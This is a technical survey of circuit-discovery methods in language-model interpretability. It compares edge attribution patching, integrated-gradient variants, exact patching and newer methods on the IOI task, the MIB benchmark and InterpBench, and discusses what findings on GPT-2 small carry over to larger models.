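| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | ARC-Challenge, Llama | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
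| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| EAP with means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP with learned replacement values | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | 0.77 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
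| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

"Blended inputs" is Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, and "blended activations" is a slower version that blends values inside the model. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) learns which edges to keep. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps an edge when the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

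On IOI in GPT-2 small, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03. On the same task in Qwen, those five range from 0.01 to 0.49, and exact edge patching falls from first place to ninth of eleven. On the model with a known circuit, exact edge patching scores 0.28, which means a correct edge outranks a wrong one only 28% of the time, worse than random.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These correlations are calculated from the published CMD scores:

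| Rankings compared | All eleven rows | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small and IOI in Qwen | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| IOI in GPT-2 small and colour questions in Qwen | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| IOI in Qwen and colour questions in Qwen | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Most of the disagreement comes from exact patching. Without it, the IOI ranking in GPT-2 small predicts the other two rankings well, largely because the methods that do poorly on it also do poorly in the other two. It is much less useful for choosing among the good methods, since the other four top methods are tied at 0.03. In Qwen, EAP's score on IOI is fifteen times that of the better EAP-IG version.

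Exact patching's poor result is surprising, since EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. But EAP also treats edges separately and scored 0.73 on the known circuit, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The results are weak evidence that exact patching is a bad method for larger models, but it did come first on IOI in GPT-2 small and then fail on the same task in another model.

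How much the choice of replacement values matters also depends on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scores 0.03 when it uses counterfactual values to find the circuit and 0.29 when it uses means. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do better because the final test uses them too. The difference is much smaller on IOI in Qwen (0.15 and 0.18) and Llama (0.01 and 0.04), so judging from GPT-2 small alone would overstate how much this choice matters in those models.

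EAP-IG does not always beat EAP either. On ARC-Challenge, where lower scores are better, EAP scored 0.18 and the two EAP-IG versions scored 0.22 and 0.37. The order was the same on the private test questions, with scores of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.38. Small differences are less reliable. On ARC-Easy in Llama, EAP and EAP-IG with blended inputs tied at 0.11 on the public questions, but EAP scored 0.20 and EAP-IG 0.10 on the private ones.

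### A second score changes the order

MIB also reports the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the faithfulness curve:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1

A higher CPR is better, and a circuit scores higher still if it favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. CPR is meant for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is meant for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

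The five methods that tied at 0.02 to 0.03 on CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small get different scores on CPR. Exact patching scores 2.30, the two EAP-IG versions 1.85 and 1.82, EAP 1.20 and UGS 0.97. The tie is therefore partly due to the use of CMD as the metric. UGS probably scores lowest on CPR because it learns to match the model's behaviour and so gains nothing from exceeding it.

A method can also have a lower CPR on IOI than on other tasks. Node attribution with integrated gradients scores 0.76 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.29 in Qwen, where random circuits score 0.28. On the colour questions, it has the highest CPR of any method tested in MIB in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. But node attribution does much worse than EAP-IG by CMD in both models, so much of its high CPR must come from circuits that exceed the full model's preference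 for the correct answer.

### What a small model makes affordable

Exact patching has to run the model once for every edge, or 32,491 times in GPT-2 small. Counted in the same way, Qwen-2.5 0.5B has about 180,000 edges and Llama-3.1 8B about 1.6 million. Llama therefore has about 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each run costs around 65 times as much because the model is larger:

49 × 65 ≈ 3,200

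A search that takes an hour in GPT-2 small would take more than four months in Llama on the same hardware. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, which excluded exact patching on the two larger models.

Learned masks are limited by memory instead. For the larger models, UGS would not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one prompt at a time. These limits are why exact patching and UGS have scores only for GPT-2 small, Qwen and the small model with a known circuit.

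EAP needs three passes regardless of the number of edges, and EAP-IG with blended inputs takes about five times as long. The version that blends activations also repeats the work for each layer, so its runtime grows faster as depth increases from 12 layers in GPT-2 small to 32 in Llama. For the gradient methods, the slowest step may be measuring a circuit's faithfulness rather than finding the circuit, as it was for Hanna and colleagues in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

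GPT-2 small is useful for checking approximations because it is small enough for researchers to compute the exact effects. For the same reason, they need approximations less there than in larger models. A method can have the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small and still be unusable on a model with several billion parameters.

### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

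Isolating Path Effects (IPE) scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of individual edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD is 0.02, level with the best methods. On IOI in Qwen, its CMD is 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits, and its CPR is 0.35, down from 2.24 in GPT-2 small. This may be because the number of paths grows extremely quickly as a model gets deeper, which makes the important ones harder to find.

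A second team combined existing methods. Averaging the scores from EAP and the two EAP-IG versions raised CPR on IOI but lowered it on the colour questions. A more complex combination that also used Edge Pruning helped on all three of the team's tests, but its gain over EAP-IG shrank from 31% to 3%.

| CPR | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
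| Average of three methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Average including Edge Pruning | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The third team changed how edges are selected after EAP-IG has scored them. Some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team filtered out edges with unstable signs. They also fixed the proportion of positive edges and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, about the same as for EAP-IG or slightly better. But on the colour questions in Llama, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

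The colour-question results come from a test set of only 50 questions, so they are noisier than the IOI results, which use 1,000 sentences. The teams' methods were also tested on MIB's private data, whereas the scores that Arad and colleagues report for the older methods match the public ones. A lead of one or two hundredths in CMD therefore means little. IPE's score worsened from 0.02 to 0.57, a change far too large for these problems to explain.

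Arad and colleagues found no clear winner across the two scores. They also note that many results are missing, possibly because the teams lacked time or hardware.

### Gains that are larger away from IOI

Testing only on IOI can also hide improvements. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a form of self-repair inside attention heads. If a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information, blocking attention to one makes the head attend more to the other, and its output stays the same. Each position then appears unimportant, although blocking both would change the output.

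Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), adjusts the gradient calculation in EAP. It spreads the head's attention more evenly when computing gradients, so that it no longer underestimates the importance of two positions with the same information. It also holds the LayerNorm scaling fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

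| CPR | EAP-IG, blended inputs | GIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 2.24 | 21% |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.63 | 2.02 | 24% |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.99 | 1.09 | 10% |
| Colour questions, Qwen | 1.16 | 2.47 | 113% |
| Colour questions, Llama | 1.05 | 1.65 | 57% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 0.98 | 1.65 | 68% |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM scores just below exact patching's 2.30. Judging by that result alone, GIM would seem a moderate improvement over EAP-IG, with no reason to use it where exact patching is computationally feasible. On the colour questions in Qwen, GIM scores nearly three times exact patching's 0.85. Edin and colleagues say the gains are especially large on multi-step tasks such as arithmetic and ARC. That fits the ARC results, but the gain over EAP-IG on arithmetic is only 10%.

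These gains are in CPR, while on CMD, GIM is about level with EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, because the CMD circuits ignore the sign of each score.

The method from *Beyond Patching*, which averages gradients over paraphrases, is another example, since it only tied with EAP-IG at finding the published IOI heads. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much performance the model loses when they corrupt each method's highest-ranked heads. On four other tasks in GPT-2 small, including gender bias and a version of subject–verb agreement, their method found more damaging heads than EAP or EAP-IG within its first ten choices.

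### Recent methods and the two scores

By 2026, more researchers were testing their methods on MIB's other tasks as well as IOI. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests the gradient method RelP in Llama on all five of the benchmark's tasks (counting the two versions of ARC separately). RelP has the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two, so it does well on tasks other than IOI. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that its method performs comparably to EAP and EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions in four model families. It omits multiple choice for GPT-2 small because that model has no circuit for the task.

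Using more tasks does not settle which method is best if the scores disagree. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method, MAttr, that led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares MAttr's circuits with those from a method called JunTALearner on all twelve combinations of task and model. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceed the full model's preference for the right answer. CMD counts this as an error, and by that score JunTALearner is far ahead. Adding up 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations gives 9.1 for JunTALearner and 1.0 for MAttr. The average CMDs are therefore

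1 − 9.1/12 ≈ 0.24 for JunTALearner

1 − 1.0/12 ≈ 0.92 for MAttr

A circuit that recovered none of the model's behaviour at any size would have a CMD of 1, so by this measure MAttr's circuits match the models very poorly, even though they are excellent at producing the right answers.

The researchers chose one of JunTALearner's scoring rules using IOI data from GPT-2 small, then applied the method to all twelve combinations without further tuning. Its good average CMD is evidence that the rule also works on other tasks and models.

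Some choices may also not carry over from IOI to other tasks and models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studies how the effect of patching one component depends on others. In the IOI circuit, heads of the same class interact with the rest of the model in similar ways, but the paper warns that researchers cannot assume such distinct classes elsewhere. Where many components share several jobs, their interactions are mixed and harder to interpret, so a method that relies on distinct classes of heads may work less well than it does on IOI.

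## Which conclusions drawn on IOI held up elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology. A detailed account of one task in one model might describe phenomena that occur in many models, just as findings about fruit flies often apply to other animals.

Conclusions drawn on IOI have held up well when they are about GPT-2 small itself. Conclusions about transformers in general have a mixed record, since they also have to hold in other models. Conclusions about which methods to trust have the weakest record, since they have to hold on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

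### Checking the circuit with another method

In the published account, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers mainly by passing on where "John" first appeared. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS looks for a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. It adjusts the weights until copying the value along that direction from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. Here the two prompts differed only in which name came first.

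Patching a single direction in the residual stream at "to", just after the S-inhibition heads, made GPT-2 small choose "John" 74.8% of the time. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute another part of that work in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, but they got a similar result here, 70%. They also searched the outputs of the heads in the ninth layer, which contains two of the four S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Leaving out either one reduced the effect more than leaving out any other head. But no single head in the layer could change the answer alone, and these two together changed it less than 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues had therefore found the most important heads in that layer, but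 the signal is spread over more heads than they listed.

### Which parts recur in other models

Wang and colleagues did not know whether other models also had heads that compensate for missing ones. Later studies found such self-repair in several model families, the kind of result we would expect if the comparison with biology holds.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, and found all the main classes of heads. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of "Mary", but the one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John" instead. This helps the model choose "Mary", and head 19.1 has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head.

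"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. After one worked example, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Only the IOI circuit used the three S-inhibition heads and the negative name mover. The Colored Objects circuit instead had three heads that collect information about which object the question is about.

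GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues guessed that the four unused heads would help if they attended to the wrong colours, so they forced them to do so:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative name mover | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

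After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. This shows that the altered heads affect the rest of the model as the IOI circuit predicts. It does not show that the model could do the task better by itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

Colored Objects was a favourable choice, because Merullo and colleagues had already noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy. The IOI circuit included only 3 of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities. The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects was also less clear in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of these heads still copied words from the prompt.

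*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the Pythia models. As Pythia-160M trained, heads joined and left its IOI circuit while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The larger Pythia models also had name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads. Unlike the other models, Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads. Simpler parts may be more predictable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in every random seed of Pythia-14M.

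*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares IOI in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In all six models, flipping a small set of directions at the last word inverted the answer. The number of dimensions the researchers had to remove to stop a model from doing the task varied far more. Removing 13 at the second "John" was enough in GPT-2 small, but it took 200 in Qwen2.5 and 448 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2 large and Llama-3.1, removing dimensions at one position was never enough.

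The same study tried a simpler way of finding a direction, which subtracts one average activation from another. On a scale where 0 means flipping the direction fully inverts the answers and 1 means it has no effect, this method scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small and above 0.94 in the other five models. Testing it only in GPT-2 small would have suggested that it partly worked.

The task itself does not require the published mechanism. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and no ordinary words. A model with one layer and two heads got every answer right. One head mostly adds the scores of both names, and the other mostly adds the difference between them:

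(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

In a model trained on all 60 possible sequences, the wrong name roughly cancels out, without the several steps that GPT-2 small uses. Because the model saw every sequence during training, its perfect accuracy does not show that it can handle new ones. But if the task can be solved in such different ways, finding S-inhibition heads and name movers in both GPT-2 and Pythia models is more informative.

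### Advice on how to patch

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used IOI to compare ways of measuring a head's effect. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", restored one head at a time to its original output, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

Measuring the probability of the original answer failed to reveal negative name mover 11.10. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and the cutoff for detection was 2.7 points. When the corrupted prompt instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.05%, and measuring it revealed neither negative name mover. The logit difference can keep falling even when the probability is near zero, and it revealed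 both heads each time. The same problem can arise on any task, because a probability near zero has little room to fall.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" also recommends swapping words instead of adding random noise to them. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise added to the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John". Noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 appear harmful, although the head normally helps. The two methods gave different results on other tasks too. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, word swaps gave the more concentrated result.

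Other researchers have followed the advice on logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda repeated it in their 2024 guide, which shares an author with the paper that gave the advice, and a study of the Mamba model adopted a version of it. The advice holds up less well when logit difference is the target of an automated search rather than a measure of one head's effect. ACDC, for example, got poor results with it on IOI.

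### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues also used IOI to show how DAS can mislead. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v gives

new activation = a_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where a_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B are the two prompts' values along v.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

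0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ changes with the input but is not connected to the output, while h₂ is connected but is zero for every input. If a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to carry the input to the output.

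In GPT-2 small, they looked for a similar case in the ninth MLP layer, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers "John" on average.

| What the patch replaces | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
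|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main name movers do not read it.)

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model, even though the direction within it seems important when patched alone. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They then found the same pattern in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where a direction could change the location the model gave for a landmark but lost its effect when its disconnected part was removed.

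Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as a real part of how networks represent information. They argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part can also reject a good one. In the copying network, removing that part leaves h₃ with only 20% of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Restoring it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the output 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction, because the example has only one output and so only one connected direction. The test cannot tell the two apart here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the test is unreliable.

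Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the logit difference. The MLP patch lowered it by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a circuit often carry the same signal, so one part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the factual recall experiments came from a single pair of facts and may not work on others.

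The warning is still well supported on IOI, because patching the whole layer and randomising its weights do not rely on the disputed test. The evidence from factual recall is weaker, but patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect there either.

### The same task in a different architecture

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the task in a version of Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention heads. It reads text in order and carries information forward in a running state.

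One group of researchers focused on sentences that introduce three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and then have two of them give something to the third, whose name the model must supply. They had found that two-name sentences, like those in the standard templates, were too simple and gave misleading results.

The methods needed only modest changes. EAP with averaged gradients found a small set of edges that kept accuracy above 85%. ACDC then divided the layers into smaller parts and removed more edges, leaving a circuit with 88% accuracy on new sentences. EAP, patching whole layers, and searching for the layers that must pass information between words all singled out layer 39 (counting from 0).

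This agreement is encouraging, but nobody had an independent account of Mamba's circuit to check the edges against. Some of the edges were probably unnecessary, since removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the last word lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Much of the explanation from GPT-2 small did not carry over to a second model. Layer 39 of that model uses a convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring words, to move information about each name one position forward. Replacing one name's average representation with another's at this layer made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time.

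These representations also worked when moved between the first three name positions. GPT-2 small relies heavily on where a name appeared, but Mamba may not, or it may correct for the wrong position. Swapping representations between repeated names and first mentions worked much less well. Information about the repetition must therefore reach the names' representations before layer 39, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how.

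### A cheap check and a common reference

The best argument for keeping IOI is that it helps researchers debug new patching code. They can run the code on GPT-2 small and check in about a minute whether the main name movers and S-inhibition heads stand out, whereas on an unfamiliar task they might mistake the effect of a bug for a discovery.

A familiar task also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Wu and colleagues reran the central IOI experiment and got nearly the same numbers as Makelov and colleagues, so the two groups could argue about what the results meant instead of whether the code worked.

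The small model also allows experiments that would be very expensive elsewhere. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) takes 14 important heads and patches every possible combination of them on 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts, for a total of

2¹⁴ × 2,048 ≈ 33.6 million interventions per model

The researchers did this for GPT-2 small and for five models of the same design trained from different random starting points.

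Knowing the heads' roles also helps in planning experiments. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and could exclude backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 in advance, because heads in the same layer cannot affect one another.

IOI still isn't a good way to choose between working methods. A program that finds the name movers has passed a test for gross errors, but most of its competitors pass it too. Exact edge patching did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small and badly on the same task in Qwen, though nothing suggested that its code was faulty. EAP-IG's good average results across the MIB benchmark are a better reason to use it than its near-tie with EAP on IOI.

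Results on a common task are also comparable only if researchers run it the same way, and the conflicting accuracy figures for GPT-2 small show that they often do not.

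## How should a new method be tested if IOI is not enough?

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that no established method yields a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Researchers can instead train a model to implement a circuit they have chosen, or test circuits in ways that don't require knowing the correct one.

### Training a model around a known circuit

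The ACDC paper used two models that the program Tracr had compiled from written algorithms. The circuits in these models are known with certainty, but most of the weights are zero, which makes the models very unlike trained networks. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to train small transformers to follow the same kind of algorithm. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 such models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one performs IOI.

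The researchers first assign each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. For example, to compute the running proportion of x's, they assign an MLP to mark each x and an attention head to average the marks. They assign no step to the network's other heads.

On the string "y, x", the algorithm outputs 0.5. If the marks came from "x, x" and everything else stayed the same, it would output 1. The researchers make the same swap in the network, replacing the assigned MLP's output with its output on "x, x", and train the network to output 1 as well. This part of the method is an older technique called interchange intervention training.

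The older technique never alters the unassigned components, so they can learn to affect the answer too. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the output of an unassigned component, such as a spare head, and train the network to keep its answer at 0.5. Their strict version of the technique has three losses:

matching = Loss( A(b; V ← s), N(b; V′ ← s) )

strictness = Loss( y, N(b; U ← s) )

behaviour = Loss( y, N(b) )

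A is the algorithm, N is the network, b is the input, and s is the input that supplies the swapped value. V is a step of the algorithm, V′ is the component assigned to it, U is an unassigned component, and y is the correct answer for b.

In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues used for their main tests, swapping any one unassigned component changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. Without the strictness loss, some unassigned components had large effects.

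The circuits are less certain under other kinds of ablation. In one model, half of the unassigned components each changed at least 75% of the answers when set to zero individually. Replacing all the unassigned components at once with their means reduced accuracy to below 90% in nine of the 16 models, and to zero in one. A method that relies on these ablations could therefore reject the true circuit.

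One possible reason is that training swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so these components could become backups for each other. The researchers later added 69 models, for which they swapped a random half of the unassigned components together to discourage this. Geng and colleagues tested ten of these models using values from other prompts, and the known circuits gave the same answers as the models 97% to 100% of the time.

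The IOI model has six layers of four heads and follows a simplified, three-step version of the published circuit. The first step detects the repeated name, the second passes on a signal to suppress it, and the third raises the score of every other name. Each step belongs to a whole layer, and there are no backup or negative heads. Researchers can use it to test whether a method finds the right layers, but the model leaves out much of what makes IOI difficult in GPT-2 small.

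### ACDC and EAP change places

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 main models, which exclude the IOI model, and scored them by the area under the ROC curve for edges. The table compares ACDC with the other four. The middle column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, with ties counting as half.

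| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| SP, choosing nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| SP, choosing edges | 54% | 0.03 |

EAP came last, although it had beaten ACDC on two of the three tasks in its own paper. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. Gradients that small could ruin EAP's estimates, which rely on a single gradient.

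Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The edge version of SP did differ significantly from ACDC, but the difference was small, since 54% is close to even.

### Do these models resemble trained ones?

Researchers have doubted whether results on constructed models carry over to naturally trained ones, a concern Bayat Makou and colleagues also mention. Gupta and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that their models are at least more realistic than Tracr's. In their model that computes the proportion of x's, the weights had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinary trained network. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds and recorded how accurate each model remained without the parts ACDC rejected. These accuracies correlated at 0.80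 with those of ordinary trained networks, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models.

The models are still tiny, and each carries out a single algorithm. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, which makes it harder to isolate those that matter for any one task.

The InterpBench tasks may also be so easy that good methods all score about the same. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on ten of them, and on each task its circuits matched the model's answers at least 99.7% of the time on average. On four tasks whose circuits people had worked out, the average ranged from 34.5% on Docstring to 99.7% on Greater-Than.

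Faithfulness was also misleading less often on InterpBench. The worse of two EAP-IG circuits scored better on faithfulness in 2.5% of pairs there, compared with 24.4% on the other four tasks. Part of this gap probably arises because nearly all the InterpBench circuits were equally good, so few pairs contained a worse circuit.

Gupta and colleagues suggest treating InterpBench as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results in large ones. There is reason to doubt this, since EAP did badly on InterpBench but beat EAP-IG on the harder ARC questions in Llama. If a method does badly on InterpBench, it is worth checking whether small gradients caused the result before discarding the method.

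### Tests that need no reference circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, contain everything the model needs for the task, and have no unnecessary edges. The paper tests the circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction, and those in the two compiled models, using the set-up from the ACDC paper.

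The equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. It compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt, using the logit difference for IOI. If p is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher, the circuit passes when the results are consistent with

|p − 1/2| < 0.1

The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on only 24% of prompts, so it failed the test. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The result also depends on the set-up. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges separately at each token position, the IOI circuit scored higher than the model on more than half of the prompts.

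The independence test checks whether anything relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues replaced the values on the circuit's edges and left the rest of the model alone. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the damaged model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's. The researchers measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related and compared that with the result after shuffling one set. The IOI circuit failed (p = 0.01), so some information about the task remains elsewhere in the model. This fits the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in their own completeness test.

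A circuit passes either test when the researchers fail to detect a difference or a relationship, so it is more likely to pass when they use fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

For minimality, they removed each edge e from the circuit C and measured the average change in its score, s:

δ(e) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

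One way to decide whether a change is large enough to matter is to add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the effect for comparison. For IOI, this was repeated 10,000 times. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test shows that removing it has a larger effect than removing a randomly added edge in less than 90% of comparisons.

The IOI circuit failed this test too. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, with little effect. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backup heads. Others may exist only because of how Conmy and colleagues converted the published diagram into edges.

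All four human-made circuits failed at least one of these strict tests, so Shi and colleagues also compared them with random circuits. They tested whether each circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits, and whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

| Test | Compiled models | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
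| Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher) | Pass | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Matches the model better than random circuits of this size | – | 30% of the model | 90% of the model | 90% of the model | 30% of the model |
| Removal does more damage than removing random edges outside the circuit | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
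| Removal does more damage than removing random edges from anywhere | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

(The paper contradicts itself on Docstring. The main text counts its circuit as minimal, but an appendix says that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random additions.)

The IOI circuit is clearly much better than a random selection of the model's edges, even one with 90% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random selection that size would still lack about a tenth of the circuit's own edges.

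Measuring the damage from removing a circuit can also be misleading. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every edge in the model with values from other prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This did not happen when the edges were replaced with zeros. On IOI, this may be because replacing everything leaves the model with no preference between the two names, while replacing only the circuit makes it favour the wrong one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

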